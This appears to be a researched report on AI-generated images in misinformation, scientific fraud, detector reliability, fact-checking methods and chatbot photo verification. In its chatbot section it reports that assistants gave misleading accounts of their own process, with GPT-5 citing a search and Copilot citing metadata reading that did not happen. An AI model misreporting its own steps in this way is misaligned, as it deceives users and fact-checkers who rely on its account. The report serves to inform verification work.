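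By this measure, AI-generated content did not dominate even misinformation about the Iran war. In March, 665 of the fact checks concerned the war, so even if all 338 AI cases were among them, AI would have featured in only about half. Dufour and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a world event dominated by AI-generated misinformation "has yet to materialize", and these figures don't clearly show that one has since.

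Agência Brasil (2026) describes a survey of 1,294 fact checks by the Brazilian fact-checking agency Lupa, in which 81.2% of the AI cases dated from January 2024 to March 2026. Most known cases are therefore recent, but this figure doesn't measure what share of misinformation involves AI. *Synthetic Politics* (2025) reports that 12.33% of the images in posts on X about the 2024 US presidential election were AI-generated, and that a small group of users shared most of them. That percentage includes jokes and harmless illustrations, and false positives from automatic detection could inflate it. If the detector caught every generated image but also flagged 5% of real ones, the true share would be just under 8%.

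All counts of misinformation leave out the fakes that nobody questioned. These probably include the most convincing generated images, but also many photographs with plausible false captions.

### Fakes in elections

AI had less effect on the elections of 2024 than many people had feared. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections around the world. The cases included audio, video and text as well as images. In 39 of the 78, they found no intent to deceive. These 39 included parodies and campaign materials that candidates had openly improved with AI.

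For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, for instance by hiring a photo editor or a voice actor. The estimate was never more than a few hundred dollars. One of their examples is a set of pictures that Donald Trump shared to suggest that Taylor Swift and her fans supported him. Several were AI-generated, but two were real photographs of a supporter in a "Swifties for Trump" T-shirt. His campaign could have obtained more real photographs by handing out free T-shirts at a rally.

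A database of 78 cases can't show how common such fakes were, because journalists will have missed many. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this and cite other counts. The News Literacy Project, which recorded misinformation about the 2024 US election, found that fakes made without AI were seven times as common as those made with it. In Bangladesh, fakes made without AI were more than 20 times as common.

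PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* also concludes that AI did not drive two of the main falsehoods in the last weeks before the US vote, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief. But a researcher PolitiFact interviewed thought deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring hostility between parties and reinforcing misleading views of candidates. Counting false claims would miss much of that effect, since a picture can make a candidate look ridiculous without containing a specific false claim.

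The 2024 findings may not hold for the US midterm elections of November 2026. In April, The American Prospect's *American politics inundated with AI deepfakes* (2026) reported that most state laws on political deepfakes require political actors to disclose their use of AI but do not restrict it. Deepfakes include video as well as still images, and campaign advertising differs from anonymous posts because campaigns can pay to reach voters. The number of AI-made advertisements and the money spent on them would not show how many voters a false picture misled.

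### Do people share and believe them?

Generated images were more likely to go viral on X than edited or miscaptioned ones. Chrysidis and colleagues called a post viral if its likes, reposts and replies put it in the top 1% for the month. They then divided each category's share of viral posts by its share of all posts in their collection. This ratio averaged 1.56 for generated images, 1.02 for edited ones and 0.91 for miscaptioned ones. If these averages applied to the whole period, generated images would make up roughly a quarter of viral image posts, and miscaptioned ones would still make up more than half.

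The collection contains only posts that received a note. This could exaggerate the difference, because many unpopular generated images will be missing if users rarely notice that an image is generated until it becomes popular. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025) also found higher engagement for AI-generated misinformation than for other misleading posts. But it compared existing posts, so other factors, such as their subjects, could explain part of the difference.

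Engagement is also a poor measure of belief. Posts with generated images drew more of their engagement from likes, and less from reposts and replies, than miscaptioned posts did. People may like a picture because it is funny or because they agree with its message, even if they know it is generated.

Corrections often come too late to stop misleading images from spreading. The median wait for a first note on X was 11.7 hours for generated images and 9.4 hours for miscaptioned ones. Chrysidis and colleagues cite earlier research in which only about 11.5% of proposed notes won enough agreement to be published. In X's pilot tests, users who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost misleading posts. Another analysis found no significant reduction in engagement after the full launch, probably because the notes appeared so late.

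There is some evidence that images make false claims more persuasive. Dufour and colleagues cite studies showing that a picture beside a claim can change how accurate people think it is, and that deepfakes can alter people's memories of events. These findings are a reason to worry about misleading images in general, but they don't show that a generated image persuades people more than a real photograph with a false caption, which also looks like evidence. Dufour and colleagues did not measure how effective each kind was, but they took the lasting popularity of false captions as a sign that such captions work.

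In the labelling experiment by Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, labels on generated images reduced belief in the false claims beside them, so the pictures may have made those claims more credible by looking authentic. But the labels also reduced belief in true claims, so general suspicion is probably part of the explanation.

To isolate the effect of using a generated image, researchers would have to show the same false claim to randomly assigned groups, either as text alone, with a miscaptioned photograph or with a generated image, and compare how many people in each group believed it. Counts of likes and reposts can't replace this comparison.

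### Is the danger overstated?

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a shortage of fakes never limited political misinformation. AI makes it easier to create a false picture but not to get people to see it, and new fakes compete with old ones for the same attention. Most of the audience already agrees with the message and doesn't examine the evidence closely, so a crude fake works about as well as a realistic one. People who disagree are hard to convince however good the picture is. This would explain why old photographs and even video game footage remain effective. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* adds that alarm about AI in elections could itself reduce trust in democracy.

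The first argument on the other side is cost. A few hundred dollars is little for a campaign that wants one picture, but 110 war fakes at $300 each would cost $33,000. A government could easily pay that, but someone hoping to earn a little from clicks could not. Cheap generators therefore matter most for the many people who would never have hired someone to edit images.

Fact-checkers often expose a miscaptioned or edited photograph by searching for earlier copies and showing the original. A wholly generated image has no original, which makes it harder to refute. Dufour and colleagues found that fact checks of manipulated images included an unaltered version less often in 2023, just as AI images became common. The radar picture was easier to expose because its maker had started from a public satellite image.

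Realism matters more when people have not made up their minds. Kapoor and Narayanan say that their argument may apply best to close races in polarised countries, where voters already get as much misinformation as they want. In the first hours of a war, by contrast, many people want to know what has happened, and no genuine picture may be available yet. A generator can produce the scene they are looking for. Cesarini writes in *Flooding reality* that disinformation shifts to whatever events attract the most public attention, and that the Middle East conflict accounted for 39% of what EDMO's members detected in March. This fits the demand argument, because public interest determined the subject, but AI let people meet that demand within days with pictures of things that never happened.

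So far, the argument that the danger is overstated is stronger for elections than for breaking news, and weakest for images that only specialists can interpret. Viewers may trust a satellite picture of a bombed base, for example, partly because few people used to be able to fake one convincingly.

### Fabricated scientific images

A fabricated scientific image only has to convince an editor and a few reviewers, not a wide audience. Other researchers may then rely on the result.

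The first well-known cases were absurd. In 2024, a peer-reviewed journal published an AI-generated figure of a rat with a giant penis, and readers quickly spotted the problem. According to Popular Science's *A ridiculous AI-generated rat penis made it into a peer-reviewed journal*, the publisher said the authors had ignored a reviewer's request to revise the figures. Another reviewer said they had judged only the paper's scientific merit. AIhub's *Anyone can fake a scientific image with AI* (2026) reports two retractions in 2024 over figures with biologically impossible structures.

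A more recent case involved a much smaller change. On 18 April 2026, the New England Journal of Medicine published a picture of black casts from the airways of a man who had been exposed to a forest fire. After a commenter noticed that the numbers on the measuring tape were out of order, the authors admitted that they had used AI to move the tape. The journal retracted the report on 29 April, according to Retraction Watch's *NEJM retracts case study for AI-manipulated imagery* (2026). The authors maintain that the medical content is unchanged and have sent the journal the original images. If they are right, they made an undisclosed edit but did not invent a finding, though readers could not have known that from the published picture.

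Current generators can also reverse the apparent result of an experiment without leaving obvious errors. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT Images 2.0 to forge versions of 52 authentic images from 16 published studies, changing the apparent result in each. Some were western blots, in which dark bands show how much of a protein a sample contains. The others showed tumours grown under the skin of laboratory animals. The team used prompts such as "preserve the background and reverse the protein trend", and a usable forgery took five to ten attempts on average.

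Twenty-four researchers with PhDs, all active peer reviewers familiar with such images, then tried to tell the forgeries from the originals. They were right 50.5% of the time. They flagged 38.5% of the forgeries and the same share of the authentic images, so a flagged image was no more likely to be fake than any other. They also knew that they were looking for fakes, whereas a reviewer reading an ordinary submission may not be looking for them.

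Three commercial detectors ranged from somewhat better to no better, with AUCs of 0.790 for AI or Not, 0.733 for Is It AI and 0.485 for Illuminarty. If AI or Not's scores for genuine and forged images followed bell curves of equal width, it would catch about 31% of the forgeries at a 5% false positive rate. But it is designed for general images, and a detector trained on laboratory images might do better. The test was small and included only successful forgeries of two types of image, so it doesn't show how easily someone could falsify other kinds of scientific evidence.

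*Raw Data as the Verification Layer* cites a survey in which 250 scientists judged real and AI-generated microscope images, with expert accuracy between 40% and 51%. Gosselin (2025), in *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, tested free detectors on 48 generated and 48 authentic blots. One of them, Is It AI, caught 96% of the generated blots but also flagged 46% of the authentic ones. At those rates, if 20 out of 1,000 submitted blots were fabricated, the detector would flag 19 of them along with about 449 authentic ones, so only about 4% of the flagged blots would be fabricated.

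A false accusation can damage a scientist's career, so the threshold matters even more in science than on social media. Times Higher Education's *New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers* quotes a warning that a detector's result should never be the only basis for accusing someone of misconduct, though it can help identify cases to examine more closely.

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals ask for the original, uncropped images at submission and check their metadata. They also want reviewers to look for biological inconsistencies, such as a tumour growing at an impossible rate, instead of visual flaws. A determined fraudster could fabricate the originals too, but would then have to keep all the images, measurements and dates consistent.

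## What happens when real photographs are doubted, and how is a suspect image checked?

Once people know that generators can make convincing pictures, they can dismiss real photographs as generated. Someone facing genuine evidence of something they did can escape blame by calling it fake, a benefit that Chesney and Citron (2019) named the liar's dividend in *Deep Fakes*. They argued that some of the most dangerous lies are denials. Such denials become more believable as people learn how good fakes can be, so the dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public". People also tend to accept what fits their beliefs, and the existence of fakes gives them an excuse to reject the rest.

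If this is right, teaching people to suspect all images could backfire. Training should avoid this problem if it helps people recognise real photographs, as it did for the US intelligence analysts.

### Does calling the evidence fake work?

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested the idea in five survey experiments with 15,287 US adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Most read about it, but in two experiments some watched a video instead. The researchers then showed some participants an invented reply in which the politician called the story false or the video a deepfake. The politician either stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days or blamed political opponents. In four experiments,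 a comparison group saw no reply. Participants then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

The false claim raised support for the politician when it was used against written reports, by an average of 0.17 standard deviations across four experiments when it stressed uncertainty and 0.21 when it blamed opponents. In the first experiment, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even people from the opposing party became somewhat less hostile.

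The claim mostly failed against video. Only one of four comparisons showed a gain, of 0.14 standard deviations, when the politician blamed opponents in the November 2022 experiment. That was just after the US midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been stronger. People also knew more about deepfakes by then. Only 8% had never heard of them, down from 22% in the first experiment. If greater awareness explains the gain, the effect may have grown since.

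The experiments did not include still photographs, so they don't show whether people treat a photograph more like a video or a written report. They also ended before image generators were widely used.

Much of the liar's dividend may come simply from denying the scandal, which politicians have always been able to do. In one experiment, calling the story misinformation raised support by 0.10 standard deviations compared with apologising. A plain denial did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. Schiff and colleagues note that plain denials may have become more effective now that people worry about misinformation.

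It is less clear whether people believed the politicians. In one experiment, the share who thought the politician had made the remark fell from 44% to about 35%. Three others, which used a vaguer question, found no significant change. The false claims didn't reduce general trust in the media compared with the politician saying nothing. In a further experiment, Schiff and colleagues found that fact-checking can eliminate the politician's gain.

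A false claim that something is AI-generated can also fail when people distrust the person making it. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) reports that the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said in July 2023 that a genuine leaked recording of him was AI-generated. Of 105 popular replies to his post on X, 91.4% rejected his statement and 1.9% accepted it. Many people thought the recording, with its inside jokes and local slang, was too complex for the AI of the time, while others cited his reputation.

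Most people also rejected a recording of Sudan's army chief that really was AI-generated. But only about 10% of the reasons they gave concerned AI, while 37% concerned distrust of the source. The two cases suggest that people often judge a recording by who is sharing it, though both involved audio, and people who reply to political posts are not a random sample of the audience.

### Real photographs that people called fake

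On 28 February 2026, US strikes hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, including at least 110 schoolchildren. Days later, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted a photograph of rows of freshly dug graves. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) reports that some opposition accounts run by Iranians abroad immediately labelled the photograph AI-generated. Later checks confirmed it was authentic. Alt News (2026), an Indian fact-checking site, found an X user saying that another photograph of the burial site had been taken in Indonesia during the Covid-19 pandemic.

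An AI-generated picture of the same funeral may have made the accusation easier to believe. On 3 March, an X user posted an image of bodies wrapped in white, supposedly the school's victims. In *Image Of Bodies Wrapped In White Fabric Does NOT Show Mass Funeral*, Malashenko (2026) found several signs that the image was AI-generated, and the account it came from later admitted using AI.

Chesney and Citron described people who call real evidence fake to escape blame for something they have done. The people who called the Minab photograph fake were instead rejecting evidence from a government with a long record of lying about its own violence. Mohamed calls a genuine recording that the public rejects in this way a "perceived AI deepfake".

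People can also create such doubts deliberately. In April 2024, someone used AI to add a third leg to a genuine photograph of an injured man at a hospital in Gaza. The altered version then circulated as proof that pictures of Palestinian victims were AI-generated, and it kept circulating after an investigator traced the original. Alimardani and Rigot argue that a false accusation can succeed even if someone later disproves it, because disbelief has already spread by then.

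Well-known signs of AI can mislead people too. Saeed Ismail, a young man in Gaza, was raising money online to feed his family when accounts on the social network Bluesky accused him of being an AI creation. They pointed to garbled English on his blanket, but misspelled English is common on mass-produced textiles in places where English is used as decoration.

### What a detector's flag is worth

Detectors can make false claims that a real photograph is AI-generated more convincing. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) tested five commercial detectors on 15 authentic images related to the Iran war. ScamAI wrongly flagged six, ZeroGPT three and AI or Not one, while Hive and Sightengine flagged none. The average false positive rate was 13%. Fifteen images are too few to show that a detector rarely flags real images, since one that wrongly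 flags 10% of them would still have about a one in five chance of getting all 15 right.

Before that test, Hive had rated a genuine video of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in a café as 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, apparently because a filter or light edit had blurred the background. X users cited this result as proof that he was dead.

The chance that a flagged image is generated depends on the detector's error rates and on how many of the images it checks are generated. For example, a detector with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, run on 10,000 images, would flag about 90% of the generated images and 5% of the real ones.

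| | 2% generated | 50% generated |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images flagged | 180 of 200 | 4,500 of 5,000 |
| Real images flagged | 490 of 9,800 | 250 of 5,000 |
| Share of flagged images that are generated | 27% | 95% |
| Share of unflagged images that are generated | 0.2% | 9.5% |

The detector flags 90% of generated images and 5% of real ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that an image is generated by 18, however common generated images are. When 2% of images are generated, a flag raises the odds from 1:49 to 18:49. When half are generated, it raises them from 1:1 to 18:1.

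A platform that scans every upload is usually closer to the first case, because most uploads are real. If it labelled every flagged image as AI-generated, most of its labels would be wrong. A fact-checker is closer to the second case, because people mainly send in pictures that already look suspicious. But even then, fewer than half of the pictures may be generated. Generated images made up about 16% of the misleading image posts on X that Chrysidis and colleagues studied, and at that share about 77% of flags would be right.

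Fact-checkers also receive images that are harder to classify. ZeroGPT's chief executive told Blachez and colleagues that unusual lighting, high contrast and blur can cause false positives, and that news images from conflict zones often have several of these features. If a detector's recall fell to 40% and its false positive rate rose to 20%, only 67% of the images it flagged would be AI-generated, even if half of all the images it checked were.

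### How a fact-checker examines an image

Because a flag alone can't settle the question, fact-checkers also look for evidence outside the pixels, as in a case from July 2026. The US senator Mitch McConnell had been out of public view for weeks after going to hospital. On 12 July, his office released a photograph of him in a rehabilitation facility with his wife, holding a newspaper. X users said that it was AI-generated or dated from 2023. (Snopes found a watermark in a different picture, which showed him in a hospital bed.) *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release* (McCullough, 2026) describes PolitiFact's check of the photograph.

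A check usually starts with a search for the earliest copy. In June 2025 guidance, PolitiFact recommended reverse image search tools such as Google Lens and TinEye, which can show where a picture has appeared, who posted it and when. An older copy can prove that a caption is false. Finding none is weaker evidence, because the tools can't find a picture that nobody had put online. PolitiFact found no copy of the McConnell photograph from before 12 July. It did find press photographs from May 2023 of him in the same checked shirt, but the new picture did not appear to be a copy or edit of any of them.

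The next step is to identify the source and the place. In guidance from March 2026, PolitiFact warns that a blue check mark on X, or a username containing "news", doesn't make an account legitimate. Knowing the source shows who is responsible for a picture and what they might gain from it, but not whether it is real. McConnell's office, for example, was a known source but had an obvious interest in calming rumours about his health.

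A fixed landmark can provide stronger evidence about a place. Full Fact's *Fake picture of human chain around Iranian power plant circulates online* compared a viral image with satellite pictures of the Bushehr nuclear plant. The image showed the chimney closer to the sea than the dome, but the real chimney is further inland. McCullough's article mentions no such landmark in the McConnell photograph. Instead, the newspaper helped to date the photograph because the visible page appeared to match the Washington Post's sports page for 12 July. Unless the newspaper was added later, the photograph could not date from 2023.

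Other pictures of the same event can confirm what a photograph shows if they come from independent sources. Pictures and videos from the same café confirmed that the Netanyahu video was genuine. This check didn't help with the McConnell photograph, because his office was the only source. A lack of other pictures is suspicious when an event took place in a crowded square, but normal when it took place in a private room.

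Metadata can record when and where someone took a picture, but sharing the picture online often changes or removes it. Matthew Stamm, a forensics researcher at Drexel University, told PolitiFact that there was therefore no way to be certain when someone had taken the McConnell photograph. PolitiFact also found no marks with OpenAI's and Google's checking tools, but a missing mark is only weak evidence that an image is real.

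An AI tool's mark on a photograph can also come from a later edit. In January 2026, people in Nigeria called a photograph of President Bola Tinubu with Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, AI-generated. Gatekeepers News' *Presidency Debunks AI Claims Over Tinubu–Kagame Paris Photograph* (2026) traces the controversy to an enhanced version with a visible watermark from Grok, the chatbot built into X. A fact-checker who finds a mark should therefore look for an earlier copy without it.

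Photographers can prepare for later doubts by saving evidence when they take a picture. Alimardani and Rigot recommend apps such as Proofmode and Tella, which let witnesses encrypt and control the identifying data attached to their pictures. The same data can put the photographer at risk. During Iran's crackdown in January 2026, guards at checkpoints detained people whose phones contained protest footage.

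Detectors are most useful alongside this other evidence, and running more than one helps if they make different mistakes. If two detectors like the one in the example made completely independent errors and both flagged an image, the chance that it was AI-generated would rise from 2% to about 87%. Real detectors are often trained on similar images and make the same mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller.

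Detectors may also disagree because they count different things as AI-generated. In the test by Blachez and colleagues, at least one of the five tools disagreed with the others on 35 of 45 images. The researchers had used AI to edit 30 of the images, half of them only lightly. Individual tools flagged between 27% and 93% of the lightly edited images.

Two groups of experts examined the McConnell photograph, and neither found evidence of AI generation. Stamm and a doctoral student analysed the pixels with a technique from his lab, while Hany Farid's team examined the faces, lighting and shading. X users had pointed to blurry text on the newspaper, but Stamm explained that distance, viewing angle, resolution and ordinary camera compression can blur text.

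PolitiFact rated as false the claims that the image was from 2023 or made with AI. The newspaper and the lack of earlier copies are good evidence against a 2023 date. The evidence against AI generation is weaker because it consists of tests that failed to find signs of it, so that conclusion should be more tentative.

As with the fake satellite picture of the radar in Qatar, exposing the Bushehr picture didn't establish what had happened there. Full Fact noted a report that people really had formed a human chain, but could not independently verify it.

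### Can a chatbot do the checking?

Many people now ask a chatbot whether a picture is real. In replies to X users, Grok identified the McConnell photograph as exactly the same as one from April 2023. In August 2025, it also identified a recent news photograph of an underfed girl in Gaza as one taken in Yemen years earlier, according to Arab News' *Grok, is that Gaza?* (2025).

CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) reports a more systematic test from August 2025. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center gave seven chatbots ten photographs by professional photojournalists and asked whether each was real, where and when it was taken, and who took it. Only 14 of 280 answers (5%) gave the correct place, date and photographer. Every chatbot called at least one real photograph AI-generated, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high did this with six of the ten.

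The chatbots mostly failed because they described the picture in words and then searched for those words, whereas reverse image search compares the pictures themselves. Many photographs fit the same description. One chatbot mistook a kitchen damaged by an earthquake in Morocco for one shelled in Ukraine. Grok identified a flood in Valencia as one in Venice because someone's shirt had "Venice Beach" on it.

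The chatbots' explanations were also unreliable. GPT-5 labeled a Reuters photograph of Gaza as AI-generated, and its stated reason was that a thorough search had not found the picture in any reputable news outlet. Microsoft's Copilot listed reading a file's metadata as one of its steps, but the file was a screenshot that contained none. Fact-checkers therefore can't assume that a chatbot has carried out the steps in its explanation.

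Chatbots also mistake generated images for real ones. In November 2025, RNZ (2025) carried a report by the news agency AFP about a supposed protest picture made with Google's Gemini. Both Gemini and Copilot had identified it as genuine.

In February 2026, Full Fact began asking ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Gemini about claims it was checking, just before it published each article. It recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and one version of Gemini said the Bushehr picture was real. The trial also covered videos and written claims, and Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the results don't give an error rate.

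The companies raised reasonable objections. OpenAI pointed out that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the images, so ChatGPT may not have had access to some of the pictures. Google said Full Fact had used outdated models through a channel for developers, and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company tried them later. But by then the chatbots could probably find Full Fact's articles. Several gave corrected answers after those articles appeared, though Grok still described the Bushehr picture as real.

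Newer models seem to do better, though not well enough to rely on. GPT-5 gave fully correct answers for just over a quarter of the photographs in the Tow Center test, partly because it sometimes seemed to run a reverse image search. Of the 33 errors Full Fact lists from before its articles came out, seven involved Gemini 3.1 Pro, ten involved Gemini 2.5 Pro and 11 involved Gemini 2.5 Flash. But Gemini 3.1 Pro called real footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated, and did so again after Full Fact published its article. Neither test covers models released since mid-2026.

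Chatbots can still help fact-checkers find clues, especially when a picture has no earlier copy online. Most of the chatbots in the Tow Center test could read blurry signs in a photograph of a Los Angeles protest, which helped them identify the exact location. CJR also cites a test by the investigative group Bellingcat in which several ChatGPT models were better than Google Lens at locating pictures. A fact-checker can then compare the suggested place with maps and satellite images.
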